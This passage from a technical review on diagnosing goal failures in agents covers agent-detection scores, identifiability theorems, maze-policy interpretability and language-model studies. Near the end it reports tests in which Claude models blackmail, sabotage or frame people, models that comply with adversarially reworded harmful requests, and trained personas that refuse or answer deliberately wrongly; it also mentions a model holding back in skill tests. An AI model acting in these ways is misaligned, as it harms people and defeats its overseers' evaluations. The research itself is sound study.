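The 66-step path is encouraging because it shows that an agent that has lost some of its skill can still score as an agent. The last two rows call for caution, because an agent that changes its goal partway looks like a device unless the calculation allows for the change.

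The number of candidate goals also affects the score. Suppose a system walks 19 steps to the right along an open row and stops at the wall. Under Orseau's formulas, this path has a probability of 0.00065 if the system is a device and 0.05 if it is an agent whose goal is the last square. If that square is one of four equally weighted candidates, the path's probability under the agent hypothesis falls to 0.0125, and the probability that the system is an agent is 0.95. With 400 candidates, these figures fall to 0.000125 and 0.16, although the behaviour is the same. Placing an obstacle across the route, as in the earlier test for a habit, is a better way to distinguish a habit of going right from a goal of reaching the wall.

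Langosco and colleagues computed the score only for their grid, not for their CoinRun or maze agents. Computing it requires finding the best action in each situation along the path for every candidate goal, which soon becomes intractable in a larger world. It is also hard to decide which goals deserve weight. Choosing which devices to include is similarly difficult, because if they include every possible program, some will contain a planner, and any agent then also counts as a device.

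### Changing what the actions do

A score based on paths depends only on what a system did. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it isn't trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a mouse on ice in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, goes the way it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The table gives the mouse's chance of getting the cheese under changed conditions.

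| Conditions | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Both changes | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about each change chooses right, left, left and right, while a mouse with a habit of going right chooses right every time.

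The discovery procedure applies this idea to every variable in a causal graph. In this example, the variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The procedure assumes the tester can change the mechanism behind each variable, including the mouse's decision rule.

1. Change one variable or mechanism while holding all but one of the others fixed, and see whether the remaining one responds. Repeating this for every pair gives the arrows of the graph. The mouse's decision rule responds to the ice and to the placing of the cheese.
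2. Separate ends from means. Make the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse lands, then change the ice again. If the decision rule no longer responds, the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.
3. Make the choice irrelevant to where the mouse lands. If the decision rule still responds to changes, it is not doing so for the sake of a consequence, so discard that arrow.
4. Variables whose mechanisms still affect the decision rule for their own sake are the goals. In this example only the cheese qualifies.

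The step that separates ends from means would suit the keys-and-chests agent. If keys stopped opening chests, an agent whose goal was to open chests would stop collecting keys, while one whose goal was the keys themselves would continue. This test works only if the agent learns that the keys no longer open chests.

Kenton and colleagues handle this by imagining that the mouse returns to the grid repeatedly until its behaviour settles. A frozen policy cannot adapt in this way, so by their definition a trained policy is generally not an agent, although the policy together with its training process is. The same goes for a thermostat. If the heater cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently.

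The test shows different things depending on whether the tester retrains the system or leaves it frozen. If the tester moves the coin in CoinRun and retrains, the new policy will learn to fetch the coin, and the procedure will identify the coin as the goal. But that is the goal of the training process, which was already known, and it does not explain the network that failed. If the tester leaves the network frozen, only changes that the network can perceive are useful, such as a new wall. The tester then treats the layout as a mechanism and the route through it as the decision rule, which is a reasonable way to model the system but not the only one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that one can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version with them.

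A graph of the training process can be a poor description of the trained network. Kenton and colleagues model a policy and its critic as two agents, where the policy follows the critic's advice and the critic tries to predict the reward. But in the permeable wall experiment, the trained CoinRun policy ran past the place its critic valued most.

The proof that the procedure finds the right graph assumes that agents act optimally after every change. A mouse that wants the cheese but cannot handle the new ice fails to adapt, just as the rock does, so the procedure can miss a goal because of a capability failure. It can also identify the wrong goal if the tester leaves out a variable. If the tester doesn't record the cheese, the procedure identifies the mouse's position as its goal.

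### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with an amount. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction when an observer assumes that the agent pursues a utility function U, compared with guessing at random:

```
MEG(U)  =  max over β of the average, over the agent's paths, of
           Σ over steps  [ log p_β(action | situation) − log(1 / number of actions) ]

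for a single choice:   p_β(action)  ∝  exp(β · expected utility of the action)
```

Here p_β models an agent that pursues U with competence β. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. Of all the policies that achieve the same expected utility, p_β is the most random, so using it requires as few assumptions as possible about how the agent achieves that utility.

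Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes to it 80 per cent of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best fit is β = log 2, where p_β also picks the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Each further choice raises the maximum, so a tester comparing levels of different lengths should divide each score by its maximum.

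β can also be negative, which sets a trap. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that such behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident, but they note that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. A diagnosis needs that sign. The agent that followed a misleading partner through the coloured spheres earned far less than a random one, so its score for the intended reward would be positive. A tester who ignored the sign could conclude that it was still pursuing the right order.

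If the goal is unknown, a program can search a class of utility functions, for instance with a neural network, and report the highest score. If the class is too rich, some function in it will fit any behaviour. Suppose a frozen network meets a fork in each of ten mazes. Its choices follow no pattern across mazes, but it always makes the same choice in the same maze. A utility function that assigns higher utility to the left branch in maze 1, the right branch in maze 2 and so on, matching the network's choices, predicts every choice and gets the maximum score of 6.9. A utility function that depends only on cheese and corners would probably score much lower.

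MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility can depend directly on its actions, so they define utilities over situations instead. This may not be enough, as the ten mazes show. MEG takes the maximum over candidate goals, so adding candidates can never lower it, whereas each new candidate in the agent–device score reduces the weight of the others. One safeguard is to fit the utility function on some mazes and score it on others, much as Brown and Young tested their preference scores on held-out pairs.

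The paper's experiments do not include a distribution shift, but they do show how the score responds to lost skill. They use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal in the top right corner, a cliff along the top row, and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. One experiment replaced a growing share of an optimal policy's moves with random ones:

| Share of random moves | Score for the true reward | Highest score found by the search |
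|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

For comparison, an optimal policy with a one-square goal scored 37.8 for its true reward. A little clumsiness therefore removed most of the evidence that the policy was pursuing its own reward, while the search found another utility function that explained the policy's behaviour much better. This is probably because p_β makes costly mistakes less likely than harmless ones, whereas random stumbles are just as common beside the cliff as elsewhere. A tester who compared only the two columns might diagnose a wrong goal in an agent that had only become clumsy.

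In the other experiment, the same error could occur without any loss of skill. The researchers widened the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each width. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier goal is more likely to be reached by accident. The search still found scores between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest part of the goal, and a narrower goal than the real one explained that behaviour better.

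MEG also depends on which situations the agent visits. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they take different first actions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring behaviour under interventions might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour after a shift, from goals that merely correlate with them. This would be an invariance test for goals, but they leave it to future work.

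### Choosing among the scores

| | Agent–device score | Causal discovery | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Paths, and a model of the environment | Experiments on each mechanism, with a chance to adapt | Paths or the policy, and the ability to run other policies in the environment |
| Candidate goals needed | A weighted list | None, but the goal must be among the variables | One goal, or a class to search |
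| Can miss a goal when | The goal changes midway, or the list is long | The agent cannot adapt or does not notice the change | The agent makes costly slips |
| Can report a wrong goal when | A habit happens to lead to a listed goal | The real goal is not among the variables | The class is too rich, or the tester ignores the sign |

Signed MEG, computed on levels where the suspected goals conflict, is probably the most practical choice for a frozen game agent with a short list of such goals. The agent–device comparison is a useful addition because it includes habits as an explanation. The causal procedure is most useful for suggesting experiments, especially ones that tell ends from means.

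None of these methods distinguishes a wrong goal from a false belief using the agent's paths alone. Orseau and colleagues allow agents with an imperfect model of their environment, so a tester could add "wants the coin and expects it at the wall" to the candidates. But the tester could rank that candidate above "wants the wall" only through the weights chosen beforehand.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object more broadly, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that no such score is an objective measurement. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. The goal "cheese" can also be refined to "this piece of cheese" or "cheese now", with no natural stopping point. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, and the amount of computation grows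 exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

This does less damage to a diagnosis than to a general theory of goals. The tester doesn't have to settle what wanting cheese is, only which of the listed goals better predicts the agent where they conflict, and a maze without cheese is simply a bad test level. The objection about a second mouse is more serious for agents that work among people or other agents. (The scripted partner in the sphere world ignored the agent, so one can treat it as part of the environment.)

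### Tests on language models

Nobody can list every goal a language model might have and compute the best behaviour for each. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, start instead from the goal in the prompt and measure the necessary skills separately:

```
score  =  (reward earned − reward of random actions)
          / (reward its measured skills allow − reward of random actions)
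```

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. Its measurements are noisy, but it can repeat them without limit. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, then used its errors to simulate how tall a tower it could build if it measured just as carefully. Two blocks chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres. If a model's skill would allow a tower of 16 centimetres and it builds one of 15.5, its score is 0.5.

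Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers, but no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. Because all these models are from early 2025 or earlier, the ranking now matters less than the method.

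The method nearly separates capability failures from goal failures. If the reward is low but the score is near 1, the model lacks a skill. A score near 0 means it has the skill but isn't using it, and a negative score means it does worse than random. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so it doesn't show what else the model may be pursuing. It also assumes the model makes a full effort in the separate skill tests. If the model held back there too, it would appear less skilled than it is, and its score would be too high.

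Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, on text mazes. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and had more walls, which a tester could mistake for a weaker goal. The researchers therefore also tried changes that keep the difficulty the same: they reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start and goal positions. None made a significant difference.

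They then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It still reached the goal 99 per cent of the time, so a single score for reaching the goal would not have shown this tendency. In another maze, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. Its success rate there was 71 per cent with the key and 76 per cent without, too small a difference to mean much with about a hundred runs of each kind. The model's tendency to go for the key is clearer, and it resembles a mild form of the fault in the keys and chests agent.

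## What behaviour cannot settle and what internal evidence adds

Better tests can remove some of the errors in the scores for goal-directedness. Several papers prove that other errors would remain however long the tester watched the agent. But a tester can make some of the premises of these proofs false, for instance by looking inside the agent.

### One behaviour, many pairs of skill and goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward and a planner. The reward assigns a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward into a policy, so it includes the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. Any reward and planner that together produce the observed policy are a possible explanation of the agent. A wrong goal is then a fault in the reward, while a lost skill or a false belief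 is a fault in the planner.

Every reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy, because the planner can ignore the reward and output that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent in more environments cannot resolve this ambiguity. It is therefore worse than the one Amin and Singh removed by changing the maze.

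A small example shows why. A mouse meets one fork in each of two mazes, with the cheese on one branch and the corner on the other. It has four possible policies, and its reward is either for cheese or for the corner. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward, which makes 16 planners. Suppose the mouse goes to the corner both times. For each reward, four of the 16 planners produce this behaviour. If all the planners were equally likely beforehand, the behaviour does not change the odds between the two goals. The same is true with ten mazes, where there are about a million planners.

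The usual way out is to prefer simple explanations. A planner that fails only where the cheese and the corner conflict seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and find that this preference does not help. These three pairs explain any policy:

| Planner | Reward | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | Zero for everything | A habit with no goal |
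| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent takes, otherwise 0 | A goal of pressing exactly these buttons |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the agent takes, otherwise 0 | A dislike of everything it does |

Applying a planner to its reward takes only a few extra lines of code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. Each pair in the table needs only a few lines beyond the policy, so each is about as simple as an explanation can be. This assumes a programming language in which a step such as "take the best action" is short to write. Reversing both parts of a pair also adds almost no code. If a competent planner with a reward for coins explains an agent's behaviour, then so does a planner that always picks the worst action under a reward for avoiding coins.

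Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones. Their reasons concern humans, whose biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. The argument is weaker for a game-playing network. If the shortest program for its policy is "plan a route to the wall", the sensible pair is about as short as the degenerate ones, so choosing the simplest pair still does not identify the right one.

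An assumption about the planner or the reward does help if it comes from outside the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about each other's motives and mistakes. If we assume that the mouse can reach either branch and takes the rewarded one, only one of the 16 planners remains, and with that planner only the corner reward fits the behaviour. The control levels described earlier depend on a similar assumption, that a skill the agent shows where the goals agree is still available where they conflict.

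### When training leaves two goals open

Besides the policy, a tester usually knows what the designers rewarded, but this may not rule out a goal failure. Friedl and colleagues call training ambiguous between two goals if, in every training condition, the same policies are optimal for both. For example, mazes with the cheese always in the corner are ambiguous between reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. They prove that ambiguous training might produce an agent with a goal failure, given two assumptions. The first is that in some other condition, every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly by the first. The second is that the training method might output any agent that is optimal in training.

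A goal failure does not require any lost skill or false belief. The proof uses an agent that has a correct model of its world and finds the best route to the corner in every possible maze. In the training mazes, that route is also the best route to the cheese, so training does not select against the agent. When the cheese moves, the agent still goes to the corner and fails to reach the cheese.

The lemma shows only that such an agent is a possible result. Its premise of indifference describes what the developers know, but real training methods favour some agents over others. For example, among Ramanauskas and Şimşek's capable white-line agents, a strong preference for colour over shape was very rare, although the training reward fitted it equally well. Someone who knew these tendencies could use them as prior odds in a diagnosis, but the tendencies changed with details as small as the colour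 of the line.

The ambiguity itself can also be removed by adding a single training maze with the cheese outside the corner, if the training method requires optimal behaviour in every maze. Ordinary training only gets close to the best average performance, so the corner mouse needed the cheese outside the corner in about 10 per cent of its mazes.

Training the agent to report its beliefs, such as where it expects the coin to be, may not avoid these problems. Friedl and colleagues apply their lemma to this kind of training. In one of their examples, an agent learns to label pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an engineer marks its answers. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, labelling the code correctly and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same reward. The two strategies give different labels when code has faults that the engineer would miss. If the engineer makes predictable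 mistakes during training, every fully capable agent will learn to repeat them.

In a simulator, the evaluator can look up the coin's true position but not the agent's belief about it, and rewarding true answers may just teach the agent to look for the coin. The theorem covers training whose feedback depends only on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting other feedback from interpretability methods, which study the inside of a network.

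### How much a mistaken belief can explain

The medical system described earlier had the right goal but chose the wrong treatment because of a false belief. Bellot and colleagues work out when such a mistake is possible. They assume that the system does what is best according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the training environment. They then ask which decisions an observer can rule out after an intervention.

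In the example, 40 of every 100 ordinary patients already have the blood pressure that the second drug produces. The drug changes nothing for them, so their results still hold when they take it. Treatment 1 works for all 40, and treatment 0 works for 20 of them. The other 60 patients have never had that blood pressure, so either treatment might work for all of them or for none.

| Successes per 100 patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
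|---|---|---|
| Patients whose blood pressure does not change | 20 | 40 |
| Patients whose blood pressure changes | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| All patients taking the second drug | 20 to 80 | 40 to 100 |

At worst, treatment 1 does 40 points worse than treatment 0 (40 against 80), which gives the paper's lower bound of −0.4. At worst, treatment 0 does 80 points worse than treatment 1 (20 against 100), which gives −0.8. An observer could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lower bound were above zero. Neither bound is, so a system pursuing exactly the intended goal might choose either treatment, and its choice is no evidence of a wrong goal.

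Now suppose the training data is relevant to more of the patients, because 80 in 100 already have the right blood pressure. If the treatments work for the same fractions of them as before, treatment 1 helps at least 80 patients and treatment 0 at most 60, so every causal model that fits the training data favours treatment 1. With these fractions, the lower bound on treatment 1's advantage rises above zero once more than two thirds of patients have the right blood pressure. If the system still chose treatment 0, a false belief of this kind could not be the reason. The system would have to have a different goal, plan badly, or have failed to learn what its training data contained.

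A tester who suspects a false belief can use this to look for changes where the agent's training rules one out. No such change exists for an agent trained on CoinRun's original levels, because the coin was always at the wall. As the share of relevant experience approaches zero, the bounds approach −1, the lowest possible value.

Training in several environments can supply the missing experience. Suppose a new drug holds blood pressure and pulse at fixed values, and only 40 in 100 ordinary patients have both values already. The bounds are then as wide as in the table. But suppose the system has also learned from patients on an older drug that holds only blood pressure at the same value, and 80 in 100 of them have the pulse that the new drug produces. If treatment 0 again works for half of these patients and the other treatment works for all of them, the observer can rule out treatment 0. Bellot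 and colleagues prove that the bounds are tighter for an agent trained in several environments than for an agent trained in one, because the observer can use the best bound from any combination of environments.

If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, its behaviour in training does not rule out any decision. Knowing the new distribution helps a little. For older patients, 90 per cent of whom have high blood pressure, the bounds are −0.55 and −1.

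The bounds also widen if the system may have a proxy goal. In the paper's example, the system pursues a proxy for health that agrees with the intended measure at least 90 per cent of the time when that measure shows a healthy patient. Only 36 of treatment 1's 40 known successes are certain to count as successes under the proxy, and treatment 0 might count as successful for all 100 patients. The first bound falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and the second from −0.8 to −0.82. If nobody knows how the proxy relates to the intended measure, both fall to −1. Even perfect agreement about healthy patients would leave the first bound at −0.6, since the proxy might also count sick patients as healthy.

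Much of the uncertainty comes from possible hidden causes, such as a patient's general fitness, that affect both blood pressure and recovery. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten if a recorded variable accounts for this link. A level builder who places coins at random knows that no hidden cause connects the coins' positions to anything else, but the agent's own model of the game could still contain such a cause.

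### What a capable agent must have learned

Other theorems limit how wrong an agent's beliefs can be. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices by finding where its best decision changes.

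A simplified case shows how a choice can reveal a number. On one hospital ward, treatment 1 is better by 0.3. On another, treatment 0 is better by an unknown amount *x*. The observer tells the agent the probability that a patient comes from the first ward, and varies it. If the agent switches treatments at a probability of 0.4, the two advantages must balance there:

```
0.4 × 0.3  =  0.6 × x        so  x = 0.2
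```

If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and for small shortfalls its error grows in proportion to them.

The theorem takes the agent's utility function as given and requires the agent to succeed under interventions on every variable in the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment that determines its reward, which excludes mazes and platform games. Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this last assumption.

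The recovered model covers only the variables that influence the utility. In CoinRun, if the agent's goal is to reach the wall, the coin's position does not affect its success, so the agent could be perfectly robust at reaching walls without knowing anything about coins. This fits Trinh and colleagues' conclusion that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that take instructions and act in environments their actions change. Their agent receives a goal made of up to *n* steps, and fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent. An algorithm offers it choices between two incompatible goals. The action it takes shows which of the two it is more likely to achieve, and from many such choices the algorithm estimates the probability *P* that an action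 leads from one situation to another. The error is at most:

```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

If the agent is optimal and the true probability *P* is 0.5, the estimate is within 0.1 of *P* for goals of 51 steps and within 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. In an experiment with 20 situations and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The algorithm still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the model's average error shrank as goals got longer, at about the predicted rate. The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step, because their choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

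Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their algorithm derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Each calculation requires two of the three, but a tester with a failed agent has only the policy. The tester may know the simulator perfectly and still not know what the agent has learned about it.

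If an agent reliably pursues the goals it receives, the algorithm can help diagnose false beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that one can assume the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, instead of assuming that it succeeds in the real environment. The algorithm then returns that model, including its mistakes, but does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

### Looking inside the agent

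Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the observer knows only the policy. Two networks can follow the same policy but compute it in different ways, so evidence from inside a network can distinguish explanations that behaviour cannot. Internal evidence also adds variables to the causal diagram introduced at the start, where the arrow leading to the action represented skill, belief and goal together.

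A decision tree is the easiest kind of agent to read. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, training adjusts the tree directly instead of copying a finished network into one, so the tree that people read is the policy the agent runs. Each branching point compares one variable with a threshold, which is how the tree for the small lava grid revealed a rule tied to fixed locations. If no branching point depends on the target's position, the agent cannot be acting on any belief about that position, and nobody needs to move the target to find this out. However, these trees rarely have a separate part for the goal, so reading one may reveal a habit without settling whether the failure is one of capability or goal.

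Networks are much harder to read. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* studied one of Langosco's cheese-seeking agents, which has 3.5 million parameters. The researchers first examined its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, and a simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese attracts the agent more when it is close in a straight line, even if the route is long.

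The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly maps the maze. In 11 channels, the activations were high wherever the cheese was. To find out whether the network uses these channels, the researchers changed their activations and watched what the mouse did. They also computed two vectors for changing activations across the whole layer. The "cheese vector" is the layer's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations in the same maze without cheese. The "top-right vector" is its activations in a maze whose corner path reaches higher minus its activations in the original maze.

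| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere | The most likely action at the fork changes in 40 per cent of mazes |
| Copy them from a maze with the cheese in the same place | It changes in 11 per cent |
| Set one activation to a high value | The mouse often heads for the matching place |
| Subtract the cheese vector | The mouse is much less likely to go for the cheese |
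| Add the cheese vector | No effect |
| Add the top-right vector | The mouse is more likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | The mouse is no less likely to go there |

The copying experiment is the strongest evidence because it uses activations that the network produces naturally. The difference between 40 and 11 per cent shows that the channels influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's position. We would not expect 100 per cent, since the cheese's new position may lie in the same direction from the fork. Editing a single activation out of 32,768 is more striking, but the researchers chose the activation's size by hand using one maze.

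The researchers picked out 11 cheese-tracking channels by eye. Editing one or all of these channels steered the mouse less effectively than moving the real cheese, so the network must contain other circuits that track cheese.

The paper describes these channels as representing a goal, but for a diagnosis they seem more like a belief about where the cheese is. Editing them makes the mouse behave as if the cheese were somewhere else, and subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not strengthen the pursuit, as it should have if the vector controlled how much the mouse wanted cheese. A signal that cheese is present, however, may have little effect when the network has already detected it.

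The experiments also provide evidence of skill. Changing one activation involves no training, not even the brief tuning that Shah and colleagues allow, so if the edited mouse reaches a new place, it must already have been able to get there. The edits worked less well for places far from the usual path to the corner, which could mean that the mouse navigates worse there or that the corner attracts it more.

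### What would count as evidence

Each diagnosis needs an intervention as well as a reading of the network's activations. Researchers often take that reading with a probe, a small model trained to predict some variable from the activations. Richens and colleagues warn that this can leave it unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe or both. Even if the agent's network does encode the coin's position, the policy might never use it.

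| Diagnosis | What an internal finding should show | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Intact skill | The network locates the coin in the altered levels, and an edit that targets the coin makes the agent fetch it | A probe can read the coin's position |
| False belief | An internal variable places the coin at the wall when it is elsewhere, and correcting only that variable makes the agent fetch the coin | The value estimator gives the wall a high value |
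| Wrong goal | The network locates both coin and wall correctly, and changing some other part changes which one the agent pursues, by sensible routes in many layouts | An edit makes the agent move right more often |

Richens and Everitt cite a good example of evidence for a belief. A language model trained to predict legal moves in Othello encoded the state of the board. When researchers edited the encoded board, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. The edit changed the board state the model represented but not how the model used it to predict moves.

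The maze study goes some way towards showing that the mouse has the skill to fetch the cheese. It does not isolate what makes the mouse choose the corner over the cheese. The top-right vector comes closest, but it might only push the mouse up and to the right. A maze where the route to the corner first leads down or left would help to separate that habit from a goal. (Richens and colleagues also cite studies from 2023 and 2025 that report signs of planning inside agents trained without an explicit world model. A network that compares routes before it acts would be a better place to look for a separate goal.)

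Internal variables also give the invariance methods more to work with. Once a researcher has located a variable that tracks the coin, the influence of the coin on the action splits into two links:

```
coin's true position  →  internal coin variable  →  action
```

A tester can compare each link across batches of levels. If the link between the coin's position and the internal variable holds in familiar levels but breaks in the altered ones, the network no longer locates the coin properly, because it has either lost a perceptual skill or formed a false belief. If that link holds everywhere but the variable never affects the action, the agent detects the coin but does not pursue it. The familiar levels must include some displaced coins, because otherwise the tester could not tell a variable that tracks the coin from one that tracks the wall.

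If Trinh and colleagues are right about CoinRun, that agent may have no variable for the coin's position. This would count against the false belief as well as the intact skill, since a network that does not represent coins cannot store a mistaken position for one. But failing to find a variable is weak evidence that it is absent. The maze researchers, for example, found 11 channels that track the cheese and still missed part of the mechanism.

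An edit that has no effect is also ambiguous. Richens and colleagues note that expecting an agent to respond sensibly to an edited world model assumes that it can adapt to interventions. An agent that has lost a skill may not adapt, even if the edit corrected its belief. The tester should therefore try each edit first in levels the agent handles well, and give weight to a null result in the altered levels only if the edit worked in those first levels.

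## Diagnosing language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools, such as a command line or an email account, and passes the results back to it as text. The possible diagnoses of a failure are the same as for a maze-runner, but they are harder to reach because the tester knows and controls less.

A CoinRun agent gets its goal only from training, but a language model also gets goals from its prompt. The prompt includes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. Goals in the prompt can conflict with what the developer wanted, so the tester first has to decide whose intended goal to test for. A language model is also trained in several stages. Typically it learns to predict text, then imitates example conversations, then receives rewards, and a proxy goal could come from any of these stages. Outsiders rarely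 know which situations the training covered, so they usually can't tell which tests involve a distribution shift.

Skill also varies with wording. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes models that refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly but comply when it is reworded adversarially. Such a model may have failed to recognise the request, or it may have learned to refuse only requests that look a certain way. Shah and colleagues count a better prompt as tuning, so a tester can reword a task to look for a hidden skill. But new wording may also give the model a different goal or correct a false belief. The safest rewordings explain how to do the task without adding anything about which result to aim for.

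### Evidence of goal failures

Plaut wrote in 2026 that the only demonstrations of goal misgeneralization he knew of were in video games. Shah's team had offered an example in 2022, their language model that asks a redundant question, but it is a weak example, and later work comes closer to a convincing demonstration.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that fail in a known way. They gave Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, the same multiple-choice questions under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". They first trained the model on 1,500 sample answers from two invented characters, who each begin by giving a name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. The model learned to answer as each character about half the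 time.

The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent under label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero under label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

A simplified model explains why. Suppose the network picks character *i* with probability w_i, and training can change these probabilities but not the characters:

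```
w_i  ∝  exp(η_i)

change in η_i  ∝  w_i · (r_i − average reward)
```

Here r_i is the reward that character *i* earns in training. If Alice earns 0.65 under label A and Bob earns nothing, the average starts at 0.325, so Alice's η rises and Bob's falls. The formula does not depend on what either would do under label B. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every character earning less than the best one eventually disappears. If several tie for best, the one that started with the highest probability increases its lead, so chance differences in earlier training can decide which behaviour appears after a shift.

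Barzdukas and colleagues argue that this is not well described as a capability failure, since the questions are the same. That is fair, but "refuse under label B" could be a habit, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. One of their variations, in which the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one, is better evidence. To do this reliably, the model has to work out the correct answer and then use it for something other than the intended task. The researchers trained this behaviour in on purpose, so the experiment shows that training can select such a policy but not how often ordinary training creates one.

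The other evidence concerns behaviour that nobody installed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests them in fictional dilemmas where an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to reduce this misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4:

| Extra training data | Millions of tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
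|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| Near-copies in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | About 1% |

Training on near-copies of the tests improved test scores but not results on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour, even though the assistant in its training data only advised users who faced dilemmas and did not face them itself. A tester who saw only the original tests could not have told whether training had improved the model's behaviour broadly or only in situations like those tests.

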